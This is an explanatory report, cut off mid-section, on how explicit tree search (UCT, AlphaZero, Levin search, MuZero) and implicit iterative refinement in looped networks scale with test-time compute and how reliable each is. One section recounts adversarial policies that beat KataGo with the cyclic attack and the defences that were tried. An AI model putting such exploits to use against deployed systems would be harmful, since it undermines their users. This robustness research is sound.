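# Explicit search and implicit iterative refinement in planning: how each scales with test-time computation and how reliable each is

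## Two ways to plan at test time, and how their computation is counted

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out its consequences. A chess program plans when it looks several moves ahead, and a robot controller plans when it compares imagined arm movements before sending a command to the motors. Much of this work happens after training, while the system faces a particular problem and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Researchers call the computation done at this stage test-time compute, and they hope that more of it will help the same system choose better actions.

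A system can use that computation in two ways. In explicit planning, a programmer writes a search procedure that queries a world model, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. The model may be exact, like the rules of chess, or a neural network that has learned to predict these outputs. In implicit planning, a network repeatedly passes its hidden state, the array of numbers it holds between input and output, through the same layers until a plan has formed in that state. This method uses no separate world model or hand-written search procedure.

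Researchers disagree about whether implicit refinement counts as planning. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, define planning as interaction with a world model that informs the next action, which excludes implicit refinement. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, object that such definitions consider mechanism and ignore effect, so they would exclude even a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They prefer to judge a system by whether it copes with new situations, learns from little data and gains from extra thinking time. This behavioural view is more useful for comparing how the two kinds of planning benefit from computation, because the same test can be applied to both.

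### One small puzzle

Suppose a token has to move from the bottom left corner of a 7 × 7 board to the top right, and some of the squares are blocked. The corners are six columns and six rows apart, so every route takes at least 12 moves. In this example, the blocked squares leave exactly one route of that length.

The state is everything about the present situation that matters for the future, which here is just the token's square. The four actions are up, down, left and right. A move into a blocked square or off the board leaves the token where it was. Each action returns a reward, which is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward expected from that state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, a square one move from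 the goal has value 1, a square two moves away has 0.9, and the start has 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31.

These values hang together. As Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains, the Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the best policy, in a puzzle without chance, it reads

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. Both kinds of planner are ways of getting at this maximum, or at least at the action that attains it.

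### Searching a tree of futures

The start is the root of the tree. Four branches leave it, one per action, four more leave each of those, and so on. After twelve moves there are 4¹², or 16,777,216, action sequences, and one of them ends at the goal. A program that built the whole tree would query its world model once for each branch at all twelve depths, or about 22.4 million times.

Searching every sequence is unnecessary here because many sequences lead to the same square. The board has fewer than 49 open squares, so a search that discards repeated squares finishes almost at once. It finishes this quickly only because the toy problem has so few states. With four movable boxes on the same board, as in the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, there are up to 211,876 ways to place the boxes alone.

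Steering the search with a policy prior, a network's first guess at good actions, reduces computation in a way that carries over better. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) bounded the number of expansions such a search needs. Their search always expands the node with the lowest ratio d/π, where d is the number of nodes on the path to it and π is the probability that the prior gives to that whole path. It reaches the goal after at most c expansions, where c is the goal's own ratio. To prove this, they note that when the search reaches the goal, every leaf of the tree so far has d ≤ cπ. The tree has no more nodes than the sum of d over its leaves, and the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the tree has at most c nodes.

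In the puzzle, if the prior assigns probability 0.9 to each of the 12 right moves, the path has probability 0.28 and 13 nodes, so by that bound the search expands at most 46 nodes. With 0.5 on each right move, the bound is 53,248. With 0.9 on eleven moves but 0.01 on the twelfth, it is about 4,100, roughly ninety times the bound with 0.9 on all twelve. If the prior assigns zero probability to a necessary move, the guarantee no longer holds.

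Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method behind the best-known game programs, also uses a prior but keeps checking it against what the search has found. It grows the tree by simulations, each of which is one descent that adds and evaluates one new node. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the version in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. From the root, the search follows at each node the action with the highest score

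$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average value found so far below that action, P is the prior, N counts visits, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it in a single forward pass, which yields a prior for the position's actions and a value estimate, a prediction of the future reward from there. The search then uses this estimate to update the averages back up the path.

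At the start square, let c = 1 and let the prior be 0.7 for right and 0.1 for each other move. Suppose the search has run 16 simulations, 15 to the right with an average of 0.3 and one upwards that found nothing. Right then scores 0.475 and the two untried moves score 0.4, so the search goes right again. If the average for right stays at 0.3, the untried moves score higher than right after 21 simulations, and the search tries one of them. A strong prior therefore delays the alternatives without ruling them out. Other planners skip the tree and compare rollouts, which are imagined action sequences that they run through the world model from start to finish.

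### Refining a hidden state

Value iteration, a classical algorithm, solves the same puzzle from the other end. It starts with 0 on every square, then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all squares at once, using the old numbers on the right-hand side. After one pass, the square before the goal holds 1. After two passes, its neighbour on the route holds 0.9, and the numbers keep spreading backwards one square per pass. After 11 passes, the start and its four actions still have a value of 0. The twelfth pass raises the start's value to 0.31 and identifies the right first move.

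*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) shows that a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights around every square of a grid, can perform value iteration. One layer computes a score for each action on each square, a second step keeps the highest score for each square, and the result goes back into the same layer. The network learns the weights that represent the moves and the rewards. Training adjusts these weights to produce good choices, so they may not match the real moves and rewards.

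Most implicit planners have less of the algorithm built in. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form: the 2026 paper writes it as

$$n_o(r^k(n_i(x)))$$

An input network nᵢ encodes the problem x, a block r updates the hidden state k times, and an output head nₒ produces the answer. Each pass through r is an iteration. This kind of network is called a looped network, or a looped transformer if the block consists of attention layers, as in language models. Many designs also feed the original input back in at every iteration, which is called recall. A fixed point is a hidden state that another iteration leaves unchanged. The puzzle's number map reaches a fixed point as soon as the values have spread to the farthest square.

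Something similar to the one-square-per-pass picture happens in a real network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a recurrent network for Sokoban and found weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Extending the path from both ends would roughly halve the passes needed in the puzzle, from 12 to 6.

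But 12 passes is not the true amount of computation this method needs, just as 16.8 million is not the true amount for a search. The count of passes assumes that the update is correct. If the weights treat a blocked square as open, each pass spreads value through the wall. Training has to find an update that is also right on boards it never included, and the count leaves out the work of training.

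### What to count

For one decision, the two costs are roughly

$$\text{explicit} \approx \text{simulations} \times \text{cost of one model call}$$

$$\text{implicit} \approx \text{iterations} \times \text{cost of one block}$$

In AlphaGo Zero's kind of search, the computation counted for each call should include the network's evaluation of the new node. For a looped network, the total should include the encoder and the output head, which run once. For planners that compare rollouts, a product of several factors replaces the number of simulations. *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026) counts one planning event of a robot-control planner as 300 candidate plans × 5 imagined steps × 30 rounds of improvement, or 45,000 model steps. The model is small, with 18 million parameters, but planning takes a lot of computation because it calls the model so many times.

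Neither formula says how long anyone has to wait. For that, computer scientists separate the work of a computation, its total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of operations that have to follow one another. Depth sets a lower bound on running time however many processors there are, as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, note. In the robot example the 300 candidates can run side by side, which leaves 5 × 30 = 150 steps in sequence. The puzzle looks like this:

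| Method | Work | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tree, 12 moves deep | 22.4 million model calls | 12 |
| Search in order of d/π, prior of 0.9 on each right move | at most 46 expansions | at most 46 |
| 12 passes over the whole board | 2,352 updates (49 squares × 4 actions × 12) | 12 |

The comparison between 16.8 million and 12 is between the work of the tree search and the depth of the network. Both methods have a depth of 12, but 196 processors are enough to run each pass of the network in one step, while searching the tree would still take more than 22,000 steps with a thousand processors. The guided search does little work but must do most of it in order, because what it expands next depends on what it has just found. The units also differ between rows, since a model call can be a table lookup or a large network.

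Wall-clock time has to be measured separately. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) reports that convolutional layers with equal operation counts can take different amounts of time to run. Similarly, *LoopFold* (2026), on looped transformers, distinguishes training computation, sequential stages and measured delay, because the others can still differ when a comparison holds one of them equal.

Computation used in training also counts. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that absorb imagined experience into a policy during training from methods that optimise at the moment of decision. If the first kind needs T more operations in training than the second and saves c operations on every later problem, it uses less computation in total after more than T/c problems. With a T of 10¹⁵ and a saving of 10⁹, that is a million problems. However, T may be negative, because a search with a learned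 model, prior and value estimate also needs training. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the computation for training the model among the method's drawbacks, along with the computation for planning with it.

### A range, with written reasoning in the middle

The two kinds are the ends of a range. A hand-written search over exact rules is at one end. MuZero keeps the hand-written search but learns the model. In the system of Chung and colleagues, the model is still separate, but the agent also learns how to query it instead of following a programmer's procedure. Value iteration networks fix the structure of the algorithm and learn its contents. The DRC, the recurrent network of Guez and colleagues, is at the other end and fixes neither. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a hybrid, an explicit planner in which the network behind each imagined step can run for more or fewer iterations.

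Written chains of thought fall between explicit search and implicit refinement. A language model that reasons in text runs the same layers once for every token (a word or piece of a word) and adds each token to its own input. It is closer to implicit refinement because it has no separate world model. But its intermediate steps are discrete and remain in the text, and it can use them to propose a route, reject it and try another, much as a search does.

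Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare how many steps a chain of thought and a looped transformer need to solve the same problem. They treat the problem as a graph of small computations, each of which needs the results of earlier ones. A chain of thought can evaluate the graph node by node, in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. If the network is large enough, a looped transformer can evaluate all the nodes in a layer of the graph at once, in a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth. For value iteration on the puzzle, the graph has 49 squares × 12 passes = 588 nodes. A chain of thought would need on the order of 588 steps to write out all the values, while a looped transformer would need about 12 loops.

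This comparison also counts sequential steps, which indicate little about the number of operations, because a loop recomputes every position in the sequence while a written step reuses stored results. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take similar time per step, since the written step spends its time waiting on memory while the loop keeps the hardware busy. Looped language models use this tradeoff in practice.

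### Three questions about reliability

This report compares planners by how much computation they use and how reliable that computation is. To judge reliability, we ask of each planner whether its answer approaches the best one as computation grows, whether extra computation can make the answer worse, and whether it solves problems harder than those in training.

With the puzzle's true rules, value iteration provably converges. Each exact pass multiplies the largest error on the board by at most γ, so its estimates approach the true values from any starting point. The search of Orseau and colleagues is also guaranteed to reach the goal, as long as the prior gives every move in at least one solution a positive probability. If a learned model replaces the true rules, these guarantees still hold, but only for the model. The search then approaches the best plan under the model, which may treat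 a blocked square as open. A learned update has no such guarantee by default. It may have a fixed point at the right answer, a fixed point at a wrong one, or no fixed point at all.

Either weakness can make extra computation harmful. A wider search over a faulty model has more chances to find a shortcut that doesn't exist, and a deeper search accumulates errors. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, independently, a 12-step rollout is entirely correct 89% of the time and a 50-step rollout only 61%. Chung and colleagues cap the depth of their search because a learned model may fail at greater depths. In a looped network, the hidden state can drift. An update that inflates it by 1% per iteration inflates it by 13% after 12 iterations, which the output head may tolerate, and by 170% after 100. Loss of accuracy from running more iterations is called overthinking.

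A 20 × 20 board is a harder problem, since the shortest route from corner to corner has at least 38 moves. The search code needs no change, and if the prior gives every correct move a probability of 0.9, the bound rises from 46 expansions to about 2,100. This assumes that the prior, which also came from training, is as good on large boards as on small ones. The network needs 38 passes. If it was trained with 12 iterations (its training depth), then from the thirteenth pass on it computes with hidden states that training never corrected. Running it past its training depth, in the hope that the update still works, is called depth extrapolation. Tamar and colleagues avoided this by choosing the number of passes in proportion to grid size, so that information from the goal could reach every square.

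## Tree search with exact rules: what the guarantees promise

In chess or Go, the world model is the rules of the game, so it is never wrong. If a planner with exact rules still picks a bad move, it either used its simulations poorly or misjudged the positions at the edge of its tree. Researchers have proved theorems about both sources of error, but most describe what happens as the number of simulations grows to infinity. Only a few bound what a search achieves with a practical number of simulations.

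### One simulation, four phases

Each simulation of MCTS has four phases. The first three are selection, which follows the highest scores down from the root, expansion, which adds the first position outside the tree, and evaluation, which estimates how good that position is. Before programs used a neural network for evaluation, they played random moves from the new position to the end of the game and recorded who won.

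The fourth phase, backup, updates the visit counts and averages along the path. If a node averaged 0.4 over nine visits and the new result is a win, worth 1, its average becomes 4.6/10, or 0.46. In a two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the sign of the result flips at each level. When the budget runs out, the program plays the root action with the best average or the most visits.

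A node's average includes the results of every poor move the search tried below it. The average approaches the value of best play only if nearly all visits eventually go to the best move, which depends on the score used to select moves.

### Why the wrong move dies out

In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every node as a bandit problem. In such a problem a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one while wasting few coins on the others. They took an existing rule for bandits, UCB1, and applied it at each node of the tree. The result, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), follows the action with the highest

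$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

As before, Q is the action's average result and N(s,a) is its visit count. N(s) is the node's visit count, and C is √2 in the bandit version. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 80 to an action that averages 0.6 and 20 to one that averages 0.5. The first action scores 0.94 and the second 1.18, so the next simulation tries the second despite its lower average.

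The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of n independent results between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²), and the same bound applies to falling short by more than ε. Substituting the UCT bonus for ε makes the bound N⁻⁴, or one in 100 million after 100 visits.

Suppose a node at the bottom of the tree has a best action and a worse one whose expected value is lower by Δ. As long as each action's average is within its bonus of the true value, the best action scores at least its true value, and the worse action scores at most its true value plus twice its bonus. The search therefore stops choosing the worse action once that action's bonus drops below Δ/2, which happens after it has received 8 ln N/Δ² visits. With a gap of 0.1, the worse action may receive about 7,400 of the first 10,000 visits but only about 11,000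 of the first million. Its share of visits shrinks towards zero, so the node's average approaches the value of the best action.

One level up, that average is the payout of a single slot machine. The payout drifts because the choices below keep changing, but the drift fades. Kocsis and Szepesvári argued by induction that the same reasoning therefore works at every level up to the root. Because ln N grows without bound, the search keeps returning to every action, so all the averages at the root converge and the probability of picking a wrong action there tends to zero.

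The induction is flawed because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent results. Above the bottom level of the tree, results are not independent, because what the search tries next depends on what it has already found. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced the error to a lemma that wrongly assumes this independence. They also doubt that the original argument can be repaired, because earlier work had shown that even in an ordinary bandit problem, large deviations in the gambler's total losses become rare only at a polynomial rate, and the induction requires an exponential one.

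Their own proof replaces the logarithm with a larger bonus, proportional to N(s)^¼ / N(s,a)^½. For problems without chance in the moves, and a search to a fixed depth H, they show that after n simulations the value estimate at the root satisfies

$$\left| \mathbb{E}[\hat V_n(s)] - V^*(s) \right| \le \gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

where V* is the true value and ε₀ is the largest error in the value estimates at the leaves. More simulations shrink only the second term, and halving it takes four times as many. The first term stays. If the leaf estimates are off by as much as 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the search looks 12 moves ahead, an error of up to 0.14 may remain however long the program runs. The O also hides a constant that grows as the best two actions at a node come closer in value, in proportion to 1/Δ².

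*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) later extended the underlying bandit bounds to moves with random outcomes. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extended them to searches that must also choose from a continuous range of actions.

### What AlphaZero's rule changes

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero for chess, shogi and Go, uses the same rule to select actions. This rule differs from UCT only in its bonus, which is c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). The table compares how the three bonuses fall at a node with 10,000 visits. The constant is √2 for UCT and 1 for the other two, where AlphaZero's constant is c · P.

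| Rule | Bonus after 100 visits to the action | Bonus after 1,000 visits to the action |
|---|---|---|
| UCT | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Shah and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| AlphaZero | 0.99 | 0.10 |

AlphaZero's bonus falls faster than UCT's as an action collects visits, but it rises with the square root of the node's total visits, much faster than a logarithm. Shah and colleagues point out that it resembles their own bonus more than UCT's. This is encouraging, but their theorem does not cover AlphaZero's formula.

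The prior matters more in practice. UCT has to try every action once before it can compare them, and a Go position can have 362. AlphaZero's rule can leave most of them untried, but a good move whose prior is too low may then wait a long time for its first visit. Suppose c is 1, an untried action counts as 0, and the favourite averages 0.5. An action with a prior of 0.001 then gets its first visit only after about 250,000 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.0001 after about 25 million, because the wait grows with the inverse square of the prior.

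### How long the limit can take

A search algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in the limit can still take a very long time to do so. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) used a small tree to show how long. At each of D steps, the planner can stop or continue. With D = 20, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing all 20 times gives a reward of 1, but this best path looks worse and worse until its end.

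The original calculation contained an oversight, which Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected before extending the argument to AlphaZero's rule with equal priors. Consider the moment when the search first reaches the reward of 1. At every node on the way, going on must have had the higher score, although its average was at least 1/D lower than the reward for stopping. Its bonus must have made up the difference. Writing c for the product of the constant and the prior, this requires

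$$N_{\text{parent}} \ge \left( \frac{N_{\text{child}}}{cD} \right)^2$$

Each level up the tree squares the required number of visits, up to a constant factor. With c = 2 and D = 20, a node with 3,200 visits needs a parent with 6,400, a grandparent with 25,600, then 409,600, then 105 million, then 6.9 trillion. For the whole tree, the formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, about 10⁷⁷. A complete binary tree of that depth has only about a million leaves, which a program could check quickly. UCT's logarithmic bonus requires even more simulations as the tree deepens, because each level exponentiates the count below it.

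The proof of this result relies on the search repeatedly revisiting lines it has already finished, so the bound does not apply to a program that marks them as settled (Orseau and Munos suggest an infinite tree to restore it). A prior that favours continuing would also help the search. Coquelin and Munos proposed a version of UCT with a much larger bonus near the root. Its worst-case losses grow exponentially with depth rather than doubly exponentially, but it samples both root actions almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even in a tree where one branch holds only zeros and the other only ones.

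Few real problems look like the chain. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on P-games, artificial two-player games in which every move carries a random hidden number and the sign of the total decides the winner. For games of 20 moves with two choices per position, they averaged 200 runs on each of 200 trees. UCT settled on the correct move after on the order of B^(D/2) simulations, where B is the number of choices per position and D is the length of the game in moves. That is the square root of the size of the tree, and about the same as alpha-beta, the classical method of pruning a game tree. Plain random sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate. These tests used a bonus that depends on depth, so they did not measure the rule in Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that intricate proofs of exponential and worse waiting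 times cannot explain why UCT played Go well with the few simulations that a game allows.

### Better than the prior after two simulations

With a small budget, searching may be worse than not searching at all. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the prior assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that samples its action from the prior earns 0.2 on average. If it instead uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions and then picks the better one, it earns 0. AlphaZero's rule also tries these two actions first and reaches the third only on the fourth simulation. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that it sometimes tries other actions, but this noise can also make a correct prior worse.

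Danihelka and colleagues use randomness in a way that cannot do this damage. For each action, their program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the prior. The action with the highest sum is then an exact random draw from the prior, and the n actions with the highest sums are a sample of n different actions. The program evaluates those n and plays the one with the highest

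$$g(a) + \ln P(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where q is the action's value and σ can be any increasing function.

The proof compares the chosen action with a default, the action with the highest g + ln P. Always playing the default would earn exactly what the prior earns, and the default is always in the sample. If the program plays another action, that action started with a lower sum, so it must have a higher value than the default. The chosen action is therefore at least as good as the default for every draw of the random numbers, and on average the program does at least as well as the prior. In the example, the third action is among the two sampled with probability 0.49, so the program earns 0.49 if σ gives enough weight to the values.

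Unlike the convergence theorems, this guarantee holds from the first simulation, but it is much weaker. It ensures only that the action is as good as the prior's on average, so the action may still be far from the best. The proof also requires correct values, while a real search has noisy averages from a few simulations and a network. To make good use of more simulations, the program samples up to 16 actions at the root and eliminates them in rounds. With 200 simulations, it runs four rounds of 50 and drops the worse half of the actions after each.

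In experiments, the benefit was largest when there were few simulations, as the theory suggests. On a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero, which searches with a learned model, failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations per move in training, the Gumbel version matched or slightly exceeded MuZero.

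### A bound that depends on the prior

For puzzles with one player and no chance, Levin tree search, introduced by Orseau and colleagues, is guaranteed to find a solution within at most about d/π expansions, where d is the solution's length and π is its probability under the prior. If a solution has 30 moves and the prior assigns 0.9 to each correct move, the whole path has probability 0.042, and the bound is about 700 expansions. If the prior assigns 0.5 to each, the bound is 30 × 2³⁰, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁰. At a millisecond per expansion, the first search takes less than a second and the second could take a year.

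Ordering the nodes by probability alone would not be enough. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree whose root has two branches: an endless corridor, where every node has probability 1/2, and a branching tree, where the probability halves at every level. A search that always expands the most probable node follows the corridor forever and never gets past the first level of the branching tree. When the ratio includes d, it rises with each step down the corridor, so the search eventually expands deeper nodes in the branching tree.

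*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a matching lower bound. For any prior, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of d/π expansions in the worst case. The upper bound can still be loose on a particular tree. If each step has only two moves and the prior gives each a probability of 0.5, the complete tree down to depth 30 has about 2.1 billion nodes, a fifteenth of the bound.

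By the same formula, Levin tree search needs at most 22 million expansions on the 20-step chain of Coquelin and Munos with equal priors, compared with 10⁷⁷ simulations for AlphaZero's rule. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Levin tree search must be told that only a reward of 1 counts as the goal. It also stops at the first solution it expands, which may not be the shortest. In Go, the opponent chooses every second move, so there is no fixed solution path to which a prior could assign a probability.

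### When deeper search decides worse

In a game too long to search to the end, the program relies on its evaluations at the leaves. In the bound of Shah and colleagues, leaf errors shrink with search depth H by a factor of γ^H, but only because the discount factor γ is below 1. Go has no discounting, since a win after 200 moves is worth as much as a win after 100. As γ approaches 1, so does γ^H, and the bound then gives no reason to expect a deeper search to be more accurate.

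*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) recounts that in the early 1980s Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper search is less accurate, an effect called lookahead pathology. They used minimax search, which passes up the tree the best evaluation for the player to move, whereas MCTS passes up averages. A small calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose every position has two moves, every winning position has exactly one winning move, and the evaluation at each leaf is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Both moves from a lost position lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A search one move deep misjudges the lost position if either of those two evaluations is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. It misjudges a won position 9% of the time. For both kinds of position, the error rate is about 17% at two moves and about 27%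 at four, and it keeps rising with each extra pair of moves.

Chess programs nevertheless became stronger for decades by searching deeper, and Deep Blue depended on this. According to a 2010 explanation by Nau and colleagues, which the 2022 paper summarises, pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, evaluations that take only a few distinct values, and little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions. In chess, neighbouring positions usually have similar values, so the independence assumed in the calculation above does not hold. Nau and colleagues found pathology to be uncommon in real games, though it does appear in some chess sub-games and in variants of the board game Kalah. Kocsis and Szepesvári's P-game experiments do not contradict this, because their search could reach the end of the game and did not depend on an evaluation.

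### Beating KataGo

Correlated errors can be as harmful as independent ones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play, as AlphaZero did, and uses MCTS to choose its moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but could not access the weights. The adversary's own tree search used that network to generate KataGo's replies.

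The first adversary won by luring KataGo into passing too early, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped this. The next adversary found the cyclic attack, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts victory with more than 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and amateurs can otherwise beat it. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

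Wang and colleagues measured what more search does for KataGo, counting visits to the root per move, which is nearly the same as counting simulations. With Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, who tested later defences, the results are:

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | no search | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
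| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, some training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, some training on cyclic positions | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
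| May 2024, more still | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The 2022 rows are consistent with the convergence theorems, since KataGo loses less often as it searches more. But searching about 2,400 times as much, from 4,096 visits to 10 million, raised its win rate only from 2.7% to 28%, and the 28% is based on 50 games. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

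A likely reason is that the network misjudges nearly every position that contains the ring. The leaves then all return the same mistake, and averaging more of them does not correct it. Only a branch that reaches the capture would correct it, and the prior may give the moves on that branch very little probability. KataGo also cannot search every sequence of moves, because with 362 possible moves there are about 47 million sequences of three moves, more than the largest search in the table could visit.

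Retraining the network helped only against attacks already covered in its training. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, and the original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a network searching only 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack. The networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had more than twice as much training on cyclic positions, but Tseng and colleagues again trained cyclic adversaries that won most of their games against them. They also trained an adversary with an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, but was much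 less effective when KataGo searched more.

In the most thorough attempt, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, nine times. The final network beat every earlier adversary, but an adversary trained without the intermediate networks, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the final network, still won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Search did make the attack harder. Reaching the same success rate took slightly more than four times as much computation against 1,024 visits as against 256.

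Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, an image-processing network built from attention layers, to test whether the old design caused the weakness. Cyclic attacks beat that version too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents with its own blind spots may learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings, without any training game exposing the mistake.

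## MuZero: tree search inside a learned model

KataGo could misjudge a position, but it used the rules of Go to compute exactly how each move changed the board. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans without the rules. It learns a model from its own games and runs a tree search like AlphaZero's inside that model. More simulations can therefore bring it closer only to the best plan in the model, which may not be the best plan in the real game.

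### Three networks

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the work among three networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation network h turns the recent observations o (the last eight boards in Go, the last 32 frames in an Atari game) into a hidden state s⁰, which becomes the root of the tree. The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network f takes any hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value estimate.

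Each simulation adds one node by calling g and f once. Nearly all the computation is in g, which in Go has 16 residual blocks (pairs of convolutional layers) with 256 channels on a 19 × 19 grid. This takes about 6.8 billion multiplications per simulation, or 5.5 trillion for a move with 800 simulations. An Atari search takes only about 34 billion multiplications, because the hidden state is a 6 × 6 grid and the search runs 50 simulations.

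AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the next position, exclude illegal moves and stop when the game is over. MuZero's search gets only a list of the legal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can place a stone on an occupied point or keep playing after the game has been won. Illegal moves never occur in the training games, so the prior soon gives them very little probability. The network also learns to keep predicting the same value after a game ends, however far the search continues past the end.

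### Training on five imagined steps

Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, runs h on its first position, and then applies g to the actions that followed in that game, K = 5 times in a row. The loss adds up the prediction errors at every step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here u is the reward the game gave, and π is the share of visits each action received when MuZero searched that position. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's value estimate for the position after them. The last term discourages large weights.

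This loss doesn't compare hidden states with a board or a screen, so the network can discard details that affect neither rewards nor good play, such as the background colour, and use more of its capacity for what matters. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, because it only has to yield the right values. However, the loss can also miss errors in the model. In the 7 × 7 puzzle, if no recorded game went near a certain blocked square, a model that treats the square as open has the same loss as a correct one. A search that later tries a route through that square relies on a prediction that was never tested in training.

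### The scaling results of 2019

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and set a new record on the standard set of 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the trained networks with more search. In Go, MuZero had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but with up to 10 seconds it still matched AlphaZero, which searched for the same time using the exact rules.

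In Atari, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and fell a little in the longest searches. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which means following the prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that the prior had absorbed much of the benefit of searching. A better model would make more search worthwhile if inaccuracy is the limit, but more search would add little if the prior already captures most of the benefit.

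### What the search is good for

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured separately how much search contributed at each stage where MuZero uses it. Their eight tasks were 9 × 9 Go, Sokoban, two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman and three tasks that involved controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network scored 0% and the full MuZero scored 100%.

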